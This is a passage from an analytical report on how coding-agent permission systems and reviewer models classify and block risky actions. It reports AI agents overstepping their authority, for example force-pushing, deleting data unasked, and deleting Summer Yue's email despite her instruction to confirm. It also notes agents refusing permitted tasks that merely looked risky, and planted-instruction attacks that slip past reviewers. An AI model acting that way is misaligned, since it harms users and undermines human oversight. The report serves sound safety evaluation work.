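If the reviewer fails to answer, for example because the request timed out, both systems refuse to run the action. Codex also tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. OpenHands is less strict and by default asks the user when the risk is UNKNOWN. That works when a user is present, but a system that avoids prompts needs a different default.

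A system can justify blocking more actions if its agent can recover from a wrong block. In the earlier example, blocking a wanted action cost $50, so it made sense to allow a push with an expected loss of $5. If the agent could usually find an acceptable alternative, and a wrong block cost only $1, the expected cost of blocking the push would fall to about $0.99, less than the $5 expected loss from allowing it. The $1 figure would be too low for an action with no substitute, such as a push that colleagues are waiting for.

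### The five actions in all three systems

The following table uses OpenHands' default threshold, Codex with Auto-review turned on, and Claude Code's auto mode without custom rules.

| Action | OpenHands | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Runs |
| Edit a project file | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Runs |
| Install a package | Runs if MEDIUM, asks if HIGH | Reviewer decides | Reviewer allows it if the project lists the package |
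| Push to a shared branch | Runs if MEDIUM, asks if HIGH | Reviewer decides | Reviewer normally allows it in the working repository |
| Delete a shared database table | Asks | Reviewer requires clear authorisation, and denies it if critical | Reviewer blocks it unless the user named the table |

The systems make the same decisions about reading and editing, but they use different facts to decide about the other three actions. For an install, OpenHands uses the agent's own label, while Claude Code uses the project's list of packages. The project has chosen to use the packages on its list, which is evidence of authorisation but not proof that their code is safe.

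Suppose the user wants to delete a table from a test database, but the agent targets the live one. OpenHands would label the deletion HIGH and ask for confirmation, and the user would have to notice the wrong name. In the other two systems, the reviewer has to detect that the request doesn't cover the live database, which it can do only if the command or the conversation makes the target clear.

Some of these rules have changed recently. Claude Code originally blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, but it now allows them, along with pushes to most other branches of the same repository. The reviewer still checks the content for secrets, and it judges a push to a separate branch named `production` individually. Auto mode became the default on some plans in August 2026, and Anthropic has since made it the default for new interactive sessions on nearly every plan and provider, except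 for organisations with its configuration for US health privacy law.

Codex has also changed since OpenAI published the April and May documentation used here, so some details, such as the limits on repeated denials, may now be different. Anthropic noted on August 7 that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. OpenAI also revised a review check for its coding agents in October after two internal incidents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

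### Graded judgements and two-way decisions

All three systems reduce a judgement to one of two immediate responses. OpenHands uses four labels to decide whether to run an action or ask the user. Codex's reviewer uses four risk levels and an assessment of authorisation to allow or deny an action. Claude Code's reviewer allows or blocks an action using rules instead of levels. A person can still become involved after a block, but this third response usually comes later and doesn't depend on a middle level of risk.

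Levels help most in OpenHands, where a developer can change the number of prompts by moving one threshold. Changing Claude Code's policy means editing its rules or describing which servers and repositories the organisation trusts. That takes more work, but it can distinguish a push to the company's own repository from a push to a stranger's, even though both would be labelled MEDIUM. Codex allows both kinds of adjustment, since an organisation can change the sandbox or rewrite the reviewer's policy.

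Anthropic uses graded scales to study auto mode sessions after they have ended. For a review of real sessions from May and June 2026, a model scored the severity of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale, also from 0 to 10, measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic used the two scales to separate harm users had requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

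## How accurately can actions be sorted into risk classes?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the reviewer models described above, which they tested on a two-way decision to allow or block an action. Evidence on graded labels comes from academic benchmarks, which are often small and sometimes measure something other than the risk of an action.

### Errors in Claude Code's reviewer

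In March 2026 Anthropic reported results for auto mode's reviewer on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real cases of overreach, in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overreach allowed | Synthetic data leaks allowed |
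|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced wrongly blocked calls from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40, but it also let through more of the overreach.

The value of the second stage depends on how common and how harmful dangerous actions are. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a wrong block costs $1 because the agent usually finds another way. The second stage lowers the total cost only if a dangerous action does less than about $780 of damage on average. If a wrong block costs $50, the limit rises to about $39,000. With one dangerous action in 1,000, about one block in six would be correct with both stages, compared with one in 90 with the first stage alone.

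The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. If the reviewer missed 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, since no whole number of cases out of 52 gives the first stage's 6.6%. The false positive rate is much more precise, with an interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%.

The 52 cases may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. If the reviewer tends to miss those cases too, its actual false negative rate is higher than 17%.

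### Danger and consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, and the reviewer treats the request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session.

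Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. A version of the reviewer that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

More danger levels wouldn't prevent these mistakes. If a reviewer already treats a force-push as dangerous but misjudges what the user authorised, choosing between "high" and "critical" wouldn't correct the error.

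*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on four versions of each task, which vary in how risky the task looks and whether the agent is allowed to do it. GPT-5.5 acted safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Kimi K3 was equally safe on the forbidden tasks and completed 58.7% of the permitted ones, so GPT-5.5's safety doesn't fully explain its low completion rate.

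Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to revise an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent had learned during the task. Across ten systems, this raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points. Better use of the evidence reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold normally reduces one and increases the other.

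Agents also exceed their authority when little harm results. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised action had direct harmful consequences and 20.8% when it didn't. A scale based only on harm would put many of these actions at its lowest level, even though the user hadn't agreed to them.

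### Why OpenAI's figures aren't comparable

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's Auto-review blocked 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions, so it missed 9.7%. Claude Code's reviewer missed 17%, but the tests differ. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, and synthetic cases may be easier to recognise. Codex's reviewer also checks only actions that need to leave the sandbox, while Claude Code's checks most commands. OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases, and 9.7% falls just inside the confidence interval for Claude Code's miss rate.

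The false positive rates are no easier to compare, because they depend on which actions are counted. Auto-review refused 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox, but only 0.07% of all actions, including those that ran inside the sandbox. Anthropic's 0.4% lies between these two figures.

Some apparent errors are disagreements about which actions are serious enough to block. Auto-review stopped 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added attacks that deleted or tampered with data. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because it judged them not serious enough to block, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed. A severity level could have recorded that judgement, but someone would still have had to decide which levels to block.

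### How well models assign graded labels

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's actions, mainly with fixed rules. The program gives each action one of five risk levels, from none to critical, and separately decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it for review. In a test on 300 actions using rules alone, it made the right decision for 95.0% of them but chose the right level for only 73.7%.

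In a run with four extra rules, AgentTrust got 73 levels wrong, but about 35 of those errors confused high with critical and didn't change the decision. Merging high and critical would have raised the accuracy of the levels from 75.7% to about 87%. An early version had a fault that kept dangerous actions at medium, so only 31.3% of its levels were right. It still made the right decision 94.0% of the time, because each rule sets its decision separately from its level.

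Yang wrote both the rules and the correct answers, which probably makes all these figures look better than they would on someone else's labels.

When the rules don't settle a case, AgentTrust can have a language model rate the action on five dimensions: data exposure, impact on the system, risk to credentials, scope creep and reversibility. The model then gives an overall level and a decision. Yang doesn't test the five ratings separately. When a model also reviewed every action the rules hadn't blocked, the false negative rate fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but the false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 9.0%.

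*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls into four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. Rules first assign a level by checking for personal data, outside addresses and words such as "send" or "delete". A language model then scores the call from 0 to 1, with the levels divided at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85. With GPT-4o as the agent, Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.68% and a false negative rate of 3.93% on AgentDojo, a test of attacks that use planted instructions.

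These rates measure the whole system and are only weak evidence of how accurate the four levels are. The "false positive rate" is the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, and the "false negative rate" is the share of attacks that succeeded. By this measure, an agent with no defence has a false positive rate of 43.26%, even though it has no safety check that could raise a false alarm.

Pan and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling errors by randomly changing 10% of the scores. In their system, the share of successful attacks rose by less than half a percentage point, while the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by about 4 points.

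### Recognising a risk and acting anyway

A model that can label a danger correctly may still act dangerously. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, turned 328 risky episodes into three tests. In one episode, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. Models recognised the risk more than 98% of the time when asked about such behaviour in general terms, and 78.2% of the time when shown a log of an agent doing it. When put in the agent's position, they acted safely only 13.3% of the time.

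The last figure overstates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues chose episodes in which an agent had already done something risky, and counted only the highest safety score as a pass. They also tested mostly models from 2024. In the newer *AURA-Eval*, leading models generally acted more safely when their reasoning identified the risk. But when a request couldn't be carried out safely, about half of the small model Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even after its reasoning had described the likely harm.

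GPT-4o's rate of safe behaviour in Tang and colleagues' test rose from 9.1% to 72.3% when the same model also served as a separate reviewer, which received a simplified description of the situation. This supports separating the agent from the reviewer, as Codex and Claude Code do. It also suggests that software should enforce the threshold when an agent labels its own actions, as in OpenHands.

### Do raters agree on the labels?

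Accuracy can only be measured against a correct label, and raters don't always agree on what that label is. No published study appears to have asked the same people or models to label the same agent actions on both a two-class and a graded scale. The closest evidence comes from studies that used one kind of label for each question.

In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), experts marked individual tool calls as harmful or not. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two product specialists sorted 198 outputs from phone-operating agents into safe, unsafe and failed. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used three models to grade 6,108 tools on five levels, from read-only tools to those that could cause large-scale harm. One person then graded 150 of the tools without seeing the final labels.

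The table gives each study's agreement score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The studies calculated the score in slightly different ways, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Study | What the raters judged | Classes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* | Whether a tool call is harmful | 2 | 0.82 |
| *AURA-Eval* | Whether an action is safe | 2 | 0.76 |
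| *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* | Whether an output is safe, unsafe or failed | 3, unranked | 0.69 to 0.85 (95% interval) |
| *AURA-Eval* | How the agent responds, such as by asking or refusing | 6, unranked | 0.73 |
| *AURA-Eval* | How fully the agent's reasoning recognises a risk | 4 levels | 0.51 |
| Li and colleagues, three models | How risky a tool is | 5 levels | 0.52 and 0.86 for two collections |
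| Li and colleagues, person and final labels | How risky a tool is | 5 levels | 0.36 |

Raters tended to agree more on two-class labels, but the number of classes doesn't explain all the differences. In *AURA-Eval*, raters agreed almost as well on six types of response as on whether an action was safe. Agreement was lower on the four-level scale, but that scale measured the agent's reasoning, which may be harder to judge. On Li and colleagues' five-level scale, agreement was much higher for one collection of tools than for the other, which they attribute to the first collection's more standardised descriptions.

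The person in Li and colleagues' study gave 90 of the 150 tools the same level as the final labels, 26 a neighbouring level, and 34 a level at least two steps away. These 34 disagreements were more than close calls, and most concerned tools whose descriptions didn't make clear what personal, financial or health data they could reach. The person rated these tools more cautiously. Merging neighbouring levels would leave many of these disagreements in place.

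Yang expects raters of AgentTrust's test actions to agree more on decisions (above 0.7) than on risk levels (above 0.55), but hasn't yet tested this.

### When the same action has different risks

A fixed risk label is inaccurate when the same command can have very different effects. For example, `git push origin main` identifies its destination only as `origin`, a nickname for an address stored in the project's settings. The push is routine if that address belongs to the company's private repository, but it leaks data if the repository is public and the new files include customer records. Labeling the command "medium" would overstate the risk in the first case and understate it in the second.

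AgentTrust's rules made this kind of mistake with a command that uploads whatever data another program passes to it. They rated the command low risk and allowed it. The correct response was to rate it high risk and send it for review, because the upload could be harmless or catastrophic depending on the data.

When an action's risk depends on previous steps, reviewers can judge it better if they know what those steps were. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) includes such actions. Human raters saw the user's request, the earlier steps and the relevant policies, and judged whether the final action broke a policy. An automated auditor's agreement with the majority of raters was 0.83 on these actions, not far below its 0.88 on the whole test.

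Scale and oversight also affect how safely models act. *AURA-Eval* changes one feature of a scenario at a time, for example by sending a message to all employees instead of one person. Increasing the scale led models to act unsafely in 14 of 78 cases they had originally handled safely. Removing the chance for someone to review the action before it took effect did so in 45 of 86 such cases.

Small actions can also add up. Suppose a prompt costs $0.50 and the reviewer is perfect, so a prompt is justified only when the expected loss is at least $0.50. Deleting one email has an expected loss of $0.05, so it doesn't trigger a prompt. Deleting 200 emails one at a time has a total expected loss of $10 but still triggers no prompt. Adding risk levels doesn't help, because each deletion belongs in the lowest one. The system has to count the deletions or judge them as a batch.

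Pan and colleagues address this with a risk budget shared by all the steps in a task. Under the rule-based part of their score, deleting one internal file uses 13.2 units of a budget of 20, so a second deletion would exceed the budget. But the rules can give deleting a scratch file the same score as deleting a company's accounts, so only the language model's part of the score can distinguish them. AgentTrust instead looks for seven dangerous sequences of actions. This didn't affect its measured accuracy, because Yang's tests present each action on its own.

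### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw began deleting the email of Summer Yue, who directs AI safety research at Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails, and Yue had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes only an attempt to delete emails, so the extent of the loss is uncertain.

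The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox may have been too large, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent had to compress its record of the session to keep going, and it may have lost her instruction to wait.

A classifier that judged each deletion separately might reasonably have rated each one low-risk. The deletions were wrong because Yue had forbidden them, and their number made them serious. A permission rule enforced outside the conversation, like those in Claude Code, could have blocked the first deletion until Yue approved it, whether deletions were classed as "destructive" or "high risk".

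### Do more levels cause more mistakes?

Dividing a class into smaller levels can't make exact labels more accurate if the underlying judgement stays the same. Anyone who correctly rates an action "critical" has also correctly rated it "dangerous", but they could recognise that it's dangerous and still choose the wrong level. AgentTrust's lower score for levels than for decisions is therefore partly to be expected, because there are more levels to choose from.

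More detailed instructions might still improve the underlying judgement, for example by making a model consider reversibility before it decides. Testing this would require having the same model judge the same actions under two-class and graded instructions, which none of the studies above did.

The cost of an extra boundary depends on the responses on either side of it. In the earlier example with a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, rating the package install one level too high causes an unnecessary prompt and adds $0.36 to the expected cost. Rating the table deletion one level too low causes a prompt instead of a block and adds about $1,680.

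A middle level can also limit the damage from a wrong label. If a system can only allow or block, mistaking the table deletion for a safe action raises its expected cost from $49 to $2,000. If the same mistake only moves the deletion to a middle level, a person still reviews it. The expected cost is then about $200 if the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, but about $1,730 if the reviewer catches 13.6%.

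## How often does each scheme interrupt the user?

The number of prompts depends on which actions reach the threshold and how often the agent performs them. Suppose a programming session contains 200 tool calls: 120 file reads, 60 edits to project files, 14 package installs, 5 pushes to a shared branch and 1 deletion of shared data. A three-level scheme rates the reads low, the edits and installs medium, and the pushes and the deletion high.

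The table shows the number of prompts under each of five rules. The last column gives the session's expected cost if the reviewer catches every harmful action. It uses the earlier illustrative figures for the price of a prompt ($0.50) and for each action's probabilities and losses.

| Rule | Actions that trigger a prompt | Prompts | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on every write | Edits, installs, pushes, deletion | 80 | $41.20 |
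| Three levels, ask at medium or above | Edits, installs, pushes, deletion | 80 | $41.20 |
| Same, with edits moved to low | Installs, pushes, deletion | 20 | $17.20 |
| Three levels, ask only at high | Pushes, deletion | 6 | $24.20 |
| Ask only on destructive calls | Deletion | 1 | $46.70 |

The first and last rules both use two classes, but the first produces 80 times as many prompts as the last. The three-level scheme produces as many prompts as the first rule or nearly as few as the last, depending on its threshold. The number of prompts therefore depends far more on where a scheme starts asking for approval than on how many levels it has. The advantage of the graded scheme is that a user can go from 80 prompts to 6 by changing one setting, while a two-class scheme would have to redefine its classes.

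As in OpenHands, however, no threshold can separate edits from installs while they share a level. Moving the edits to the low level removes 60 prompts.

The rule with the fewest prompts costs the most, because it lets five pushes run with an expected loss of $5 each. The cheapest rule produces 20 prompts and matches the best policy found earlier for a perfect reviewer.

### Shell commands and remembered approvals

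Many real sessions are shorter than this one. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of 28.5 million tool calls by agents on GitHub, averages 45.6 calls per session. With the same mix of actions as the session above, a session of 46 calls would produce about 18 prompts if the system asked on every write, and one or two if it asked only for actions rated high. Long tasks take more calls. In *RoadmapBench* (2026), which tests agents on upgrading software from one version to the next, Claude Opus 4.7 made about 100 calls per task and GPT-5.4 made 163.

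The count also assumes that the system can tell a read from a write, which is difficult when the agent uses a shell. Shell commands make up 37.4% of the calls in *AgentLogs* and more than 45% in *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with programming agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the program used to ask by default about every file write and shell command. Suppose 75 of the 200 calls used the shell: the installs, the pushes, the deletion and 55 harmless searches. Under that default, the searches would raise the number of prompts from 80 to 135, although Claude Code exempted a few safe commands such as `cat`, which displays a file.

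Remembering approvals reduces the number of prompts. If the user approves the first edit and turns off prompts for later ones, the number falls from 80 to 21. If the user does the same for all four kinds of write, it falls to 4.

Many users go further and switch off most of the scheme, so frequent approval requests can lead to very few actions being checked. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

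Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped offering its strictest option, "Ask Every Time", to new users in May 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. Users can recreate it by leaving the list of allowed actions empty. A separate protection can still stop the agent from deleting files automatically in modes that otherwise wouldn't ask.

Classifying edits by location, as Codex and Claude Code do, can also remove prompts. By default, agents on the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) can read freely and edit the user's workflow and data folders, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder or submitting a workflow to run. Under this rule, all 60 project edits would run without a prompt, but a single edit to the agent's own permission file would still trigger one.

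### Asking less by knowing more

A system can also prompt the user less often without moving the threshold or adding levels, if it tracks where its data came from. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted the approvals that different agents needed on AgentDojo, the test of planted instructions mentioned earlier. Over five runs with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run for the tasks it completed.

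A second version tracked which data came from untrusted sources and who was allowed to read each piece of data. It asked for approval only when untrusted text could have influenced an action, and even then it could send data without approval to people already allowed to read it. It completed as many tasks with only 32.4 approvals. A third design, FIDES, also hid untrusted text from the planning model unless that model chose to read it, and needed 18.8 approvals.

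All of these agents could either run an action or ask the user first. Data tracking removes only the prompts that guard against attackers. If an agent misunderstands trusted instructions, the tracking detects no problem, and a mistaken deletion runs without a prompt. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that data tracking can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general.

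Their own agent, Prudentia, reduces the count further. Suppose an untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. An agent that has read the email would need ten approvals, but Prudentia can ask the user once whether to trust the email and then carry out all ten items. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The drawback is that one careless answer authorises ten actions instead of one.

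### Prompts and time

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of asking for permission in an experiment with 113 people who had no professional software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, which included booking a ride to the airport and reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a reviewer model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

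| Method | Average prompts | Average time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Reviewer model | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules by category | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

The category rules could have removed almost every prompt, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most of the reduction in prompts came from five actions that fell outside the four categories and ran automatically. Someone who chose "ask" for every category would have seen 13 prompts.

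The reviewer model reduced the time users spent on prompts much less than it reduced the number of prompts. People who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each prompt, and those with the reviewer model spent about 12. The model cleared eight actions and left ten for the user, including all seven that went beyond the user's request, so the remaining prompts probably took more thought than the ones it removed. The category rules didn't reliably save time compared with approving every action. Yan expects them to save time over longer use, because people write the rules only once.

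### OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use inside OpenAI, which separates the work of the sandbox from that of the reviewer model:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Needed to leave the sandbox | 720 |
| – Reviewer approved | 713 |
| – Reviewer denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| – Reviewer denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

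The sandbox let 92.8% of actions run without any person or model judging them. Some of these 9,280 actions were presumably reads, which a read-or-write rule would also have allowed, so the sandbox avoided fewer than 9,280 prompts compared with that rule. The snapshot doesn't count reads separately, but if 40% of the actions were writes, as in the session of 200 calls, asking on every write would have produced 4,000 prompts, and the sandbox would have reduced them to 720.

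Each of those 720 actions would have interrupted the user without the reviewer, but only three did with it, a 240-fold reduction that OpenAI rounds to "roughly 200x". A model still made a decision on all 720 actions, and no class of action was exempt from review. OpenAI describes the reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The value of having fewer interruptions therefore depends on the reviewer's error rates.

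At three stops per 10,000 actions, a user would see about one stop every 17 sessions of 200 actions each. OpenAI warns that these ratios depend on the type of work, the environment and how an organisation sets up its sandbox. An agent that mostly calls web services would cross the sandbox boundary much more often than one that edits local files.

### Figures from other products

Other companies report smaller reductions in prompts from sandboxes. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports an 84% reduction in Claude Code's prompts during internal use. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, report that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that most of the remaining requests are for internet access. The percentages have different baselines, because Claude Code at the time asked before most changes and commands,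 while some Cursor users without a sandbox may already have allowed many commands to run.

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor's reviewer model blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. Most actions never reach the model, because the sandbox or a list of allowed commands covers them. About 7% of chats include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

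At Gusto, a business software company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. This figure comes from the Gusto team's own analysis, reported in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic. The figure isn't directly comparable with Cursor's 7%, because after a denial the agent often tries another approach without interrupting the user.

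Per-session figures also depend on session length. If OpenAI's rate of 7 denials per 10,000 actions applied everywhere and denials were independent, about 13% of 200-call sessions would include at least one, but only 3% of 46-call sessions would. A company could therefore report a smaller share of sessions interrupted simply because its users' sessions are shorter.

Vorwerck also reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. All these figures come from companies describing products they sell or use, and none compares a two-class scheme with a graded one on the same work.

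The customers Vorwerck interviewed still change how often the agent asks for approval, depending on the task. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each tool call by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro built a similar tool that approved 90% of pending actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person.

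Removing every approval prompt wouldn't remove every interruption. Anthropic found in its usage study that when Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Most of the others concerned how to do the work or what the agent needed to continue.

### When extra checks save time

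An agent that misunderstands a task can waste an hour without doing anything dangerous. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often a person should check an agent's progress to avoid wasting time this way. In a preliminary study with eight people, seven disliked being able to check only at the end. When participants found a mistake, they usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first wrong one, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

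The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling model. Each step has a probability of being correct, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. A check takes time, but it limits how many steps the person must search and the agent must redo. The model works backwards from the end of the task, calculating for each verified step which next checkpoint gives the lowest expected total time.

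One task tested, filling an online shopping cart, had eight steps. Each step had an 87.5% chance of success and took about 20 seconds to redo. The chance of getting all eight right is about 34%. If the first step is wrong and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 160 seconds of work. A check after the fourth step would cut that to 80 seconds. With a more accurate agent, the same check would more often waste time, so the model would schedule fewer checks.

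Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had to review only the most recent steps.

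Scheduled checks reduced total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the mistake came late, they increased total time by 4.5%, because the earlier checks took time but found nothing.

The study's conditions favoured frequent checking. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, and many current agents make fewer mistakes on tasks this short. The measured time also included waiting for the agent, which made up 78% of the total. Someone who does other work while the agent runs loses less time to waiting, and interruptions may be more disruptive for them. The study didn't test checks after every step, so it doesn't support asking as often as possible.

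The model schedules checks based on the effort of redoing work, not on danger. It would give a harmless but error-prone series of edits several checks, and might let a reliable agent delete a database without one. Its checks also come after the steps have run, which is too late for an irreversible action. Zhou and colleagues leave other kinds of harm to future work and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

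In the session of 200 calls, a threshold of high produces six prompts, none of them about the 60 edits. That is reasonable if the only concern is damage, but if the third edit rests on a misunderstanding, the next 57 may have to be redone. Checking the agent's plan with the user once before editing starts could prevent that with far less interruption than 60 approval prompts. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they find plan checks worth answering.

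## Do users notice the dangerous action when they are asked?

A prompt prevents harm only if the person reading it recognises a dangerous action and refuses it. The weak reviewer in the earlier examples caught only 13.6% of harmful actions. That figure comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. Other studies have found much higher catch rates, but mostly among people who had good reason to expect danger.

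### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode's reviewer model on the same commands.

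| | Reviewer model blocked it | Reviewer model allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the model caught 89%. Allowing for chance alone, the testers' rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 16%.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the model. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the model wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

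People refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the cost model, at $0.50 per prompt, this drop raises the expected loss needed to justify a prompt from about $3 to $10. A push to a shared branch, with its expected loss of $5, would be worth a prompt early in the session but not late.

Fatigue during the session explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers.

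### Limits and criticism of the experiment

The testers were paid to complete a task on an artificial project, so they had less reason to stop at a dangerous command than a programmer whose own work it would delete. But they may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the results whether a few people would catch most of them or everyone would catch a few.

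Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have caught about as many dangerous ones. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, they noticed some of the danger.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result while announcing that auto mode would become the default. "Clearly dangerous" commands may also be easier for the model to catch than real overreach, 17% of which it missed in Anthropic's earlier test. The comparison is with an average tester, and Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

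Willison accepts that asking people to approve actions every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about planted instructions. For example, a package's documentation might tell the agent to run a harmless-sounding download tool before the tests, and that tool might steal data. He doubts that any reviewer model could catch this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

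In a forum discussion started by eicker, anonymous users questioned who the testers were and objected to removing people from the decision. One blamed the design of the prompts, saying nobody reviews the thirtieth request to run `grep`, a text-search command. That criticism fits the decline during sessions and applies to any scheme that requires approval for harmless reads.

### A game with 409,000 decisions

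People did far better in a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure, and lose points for approving threats or blocking safe commands. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats.

| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
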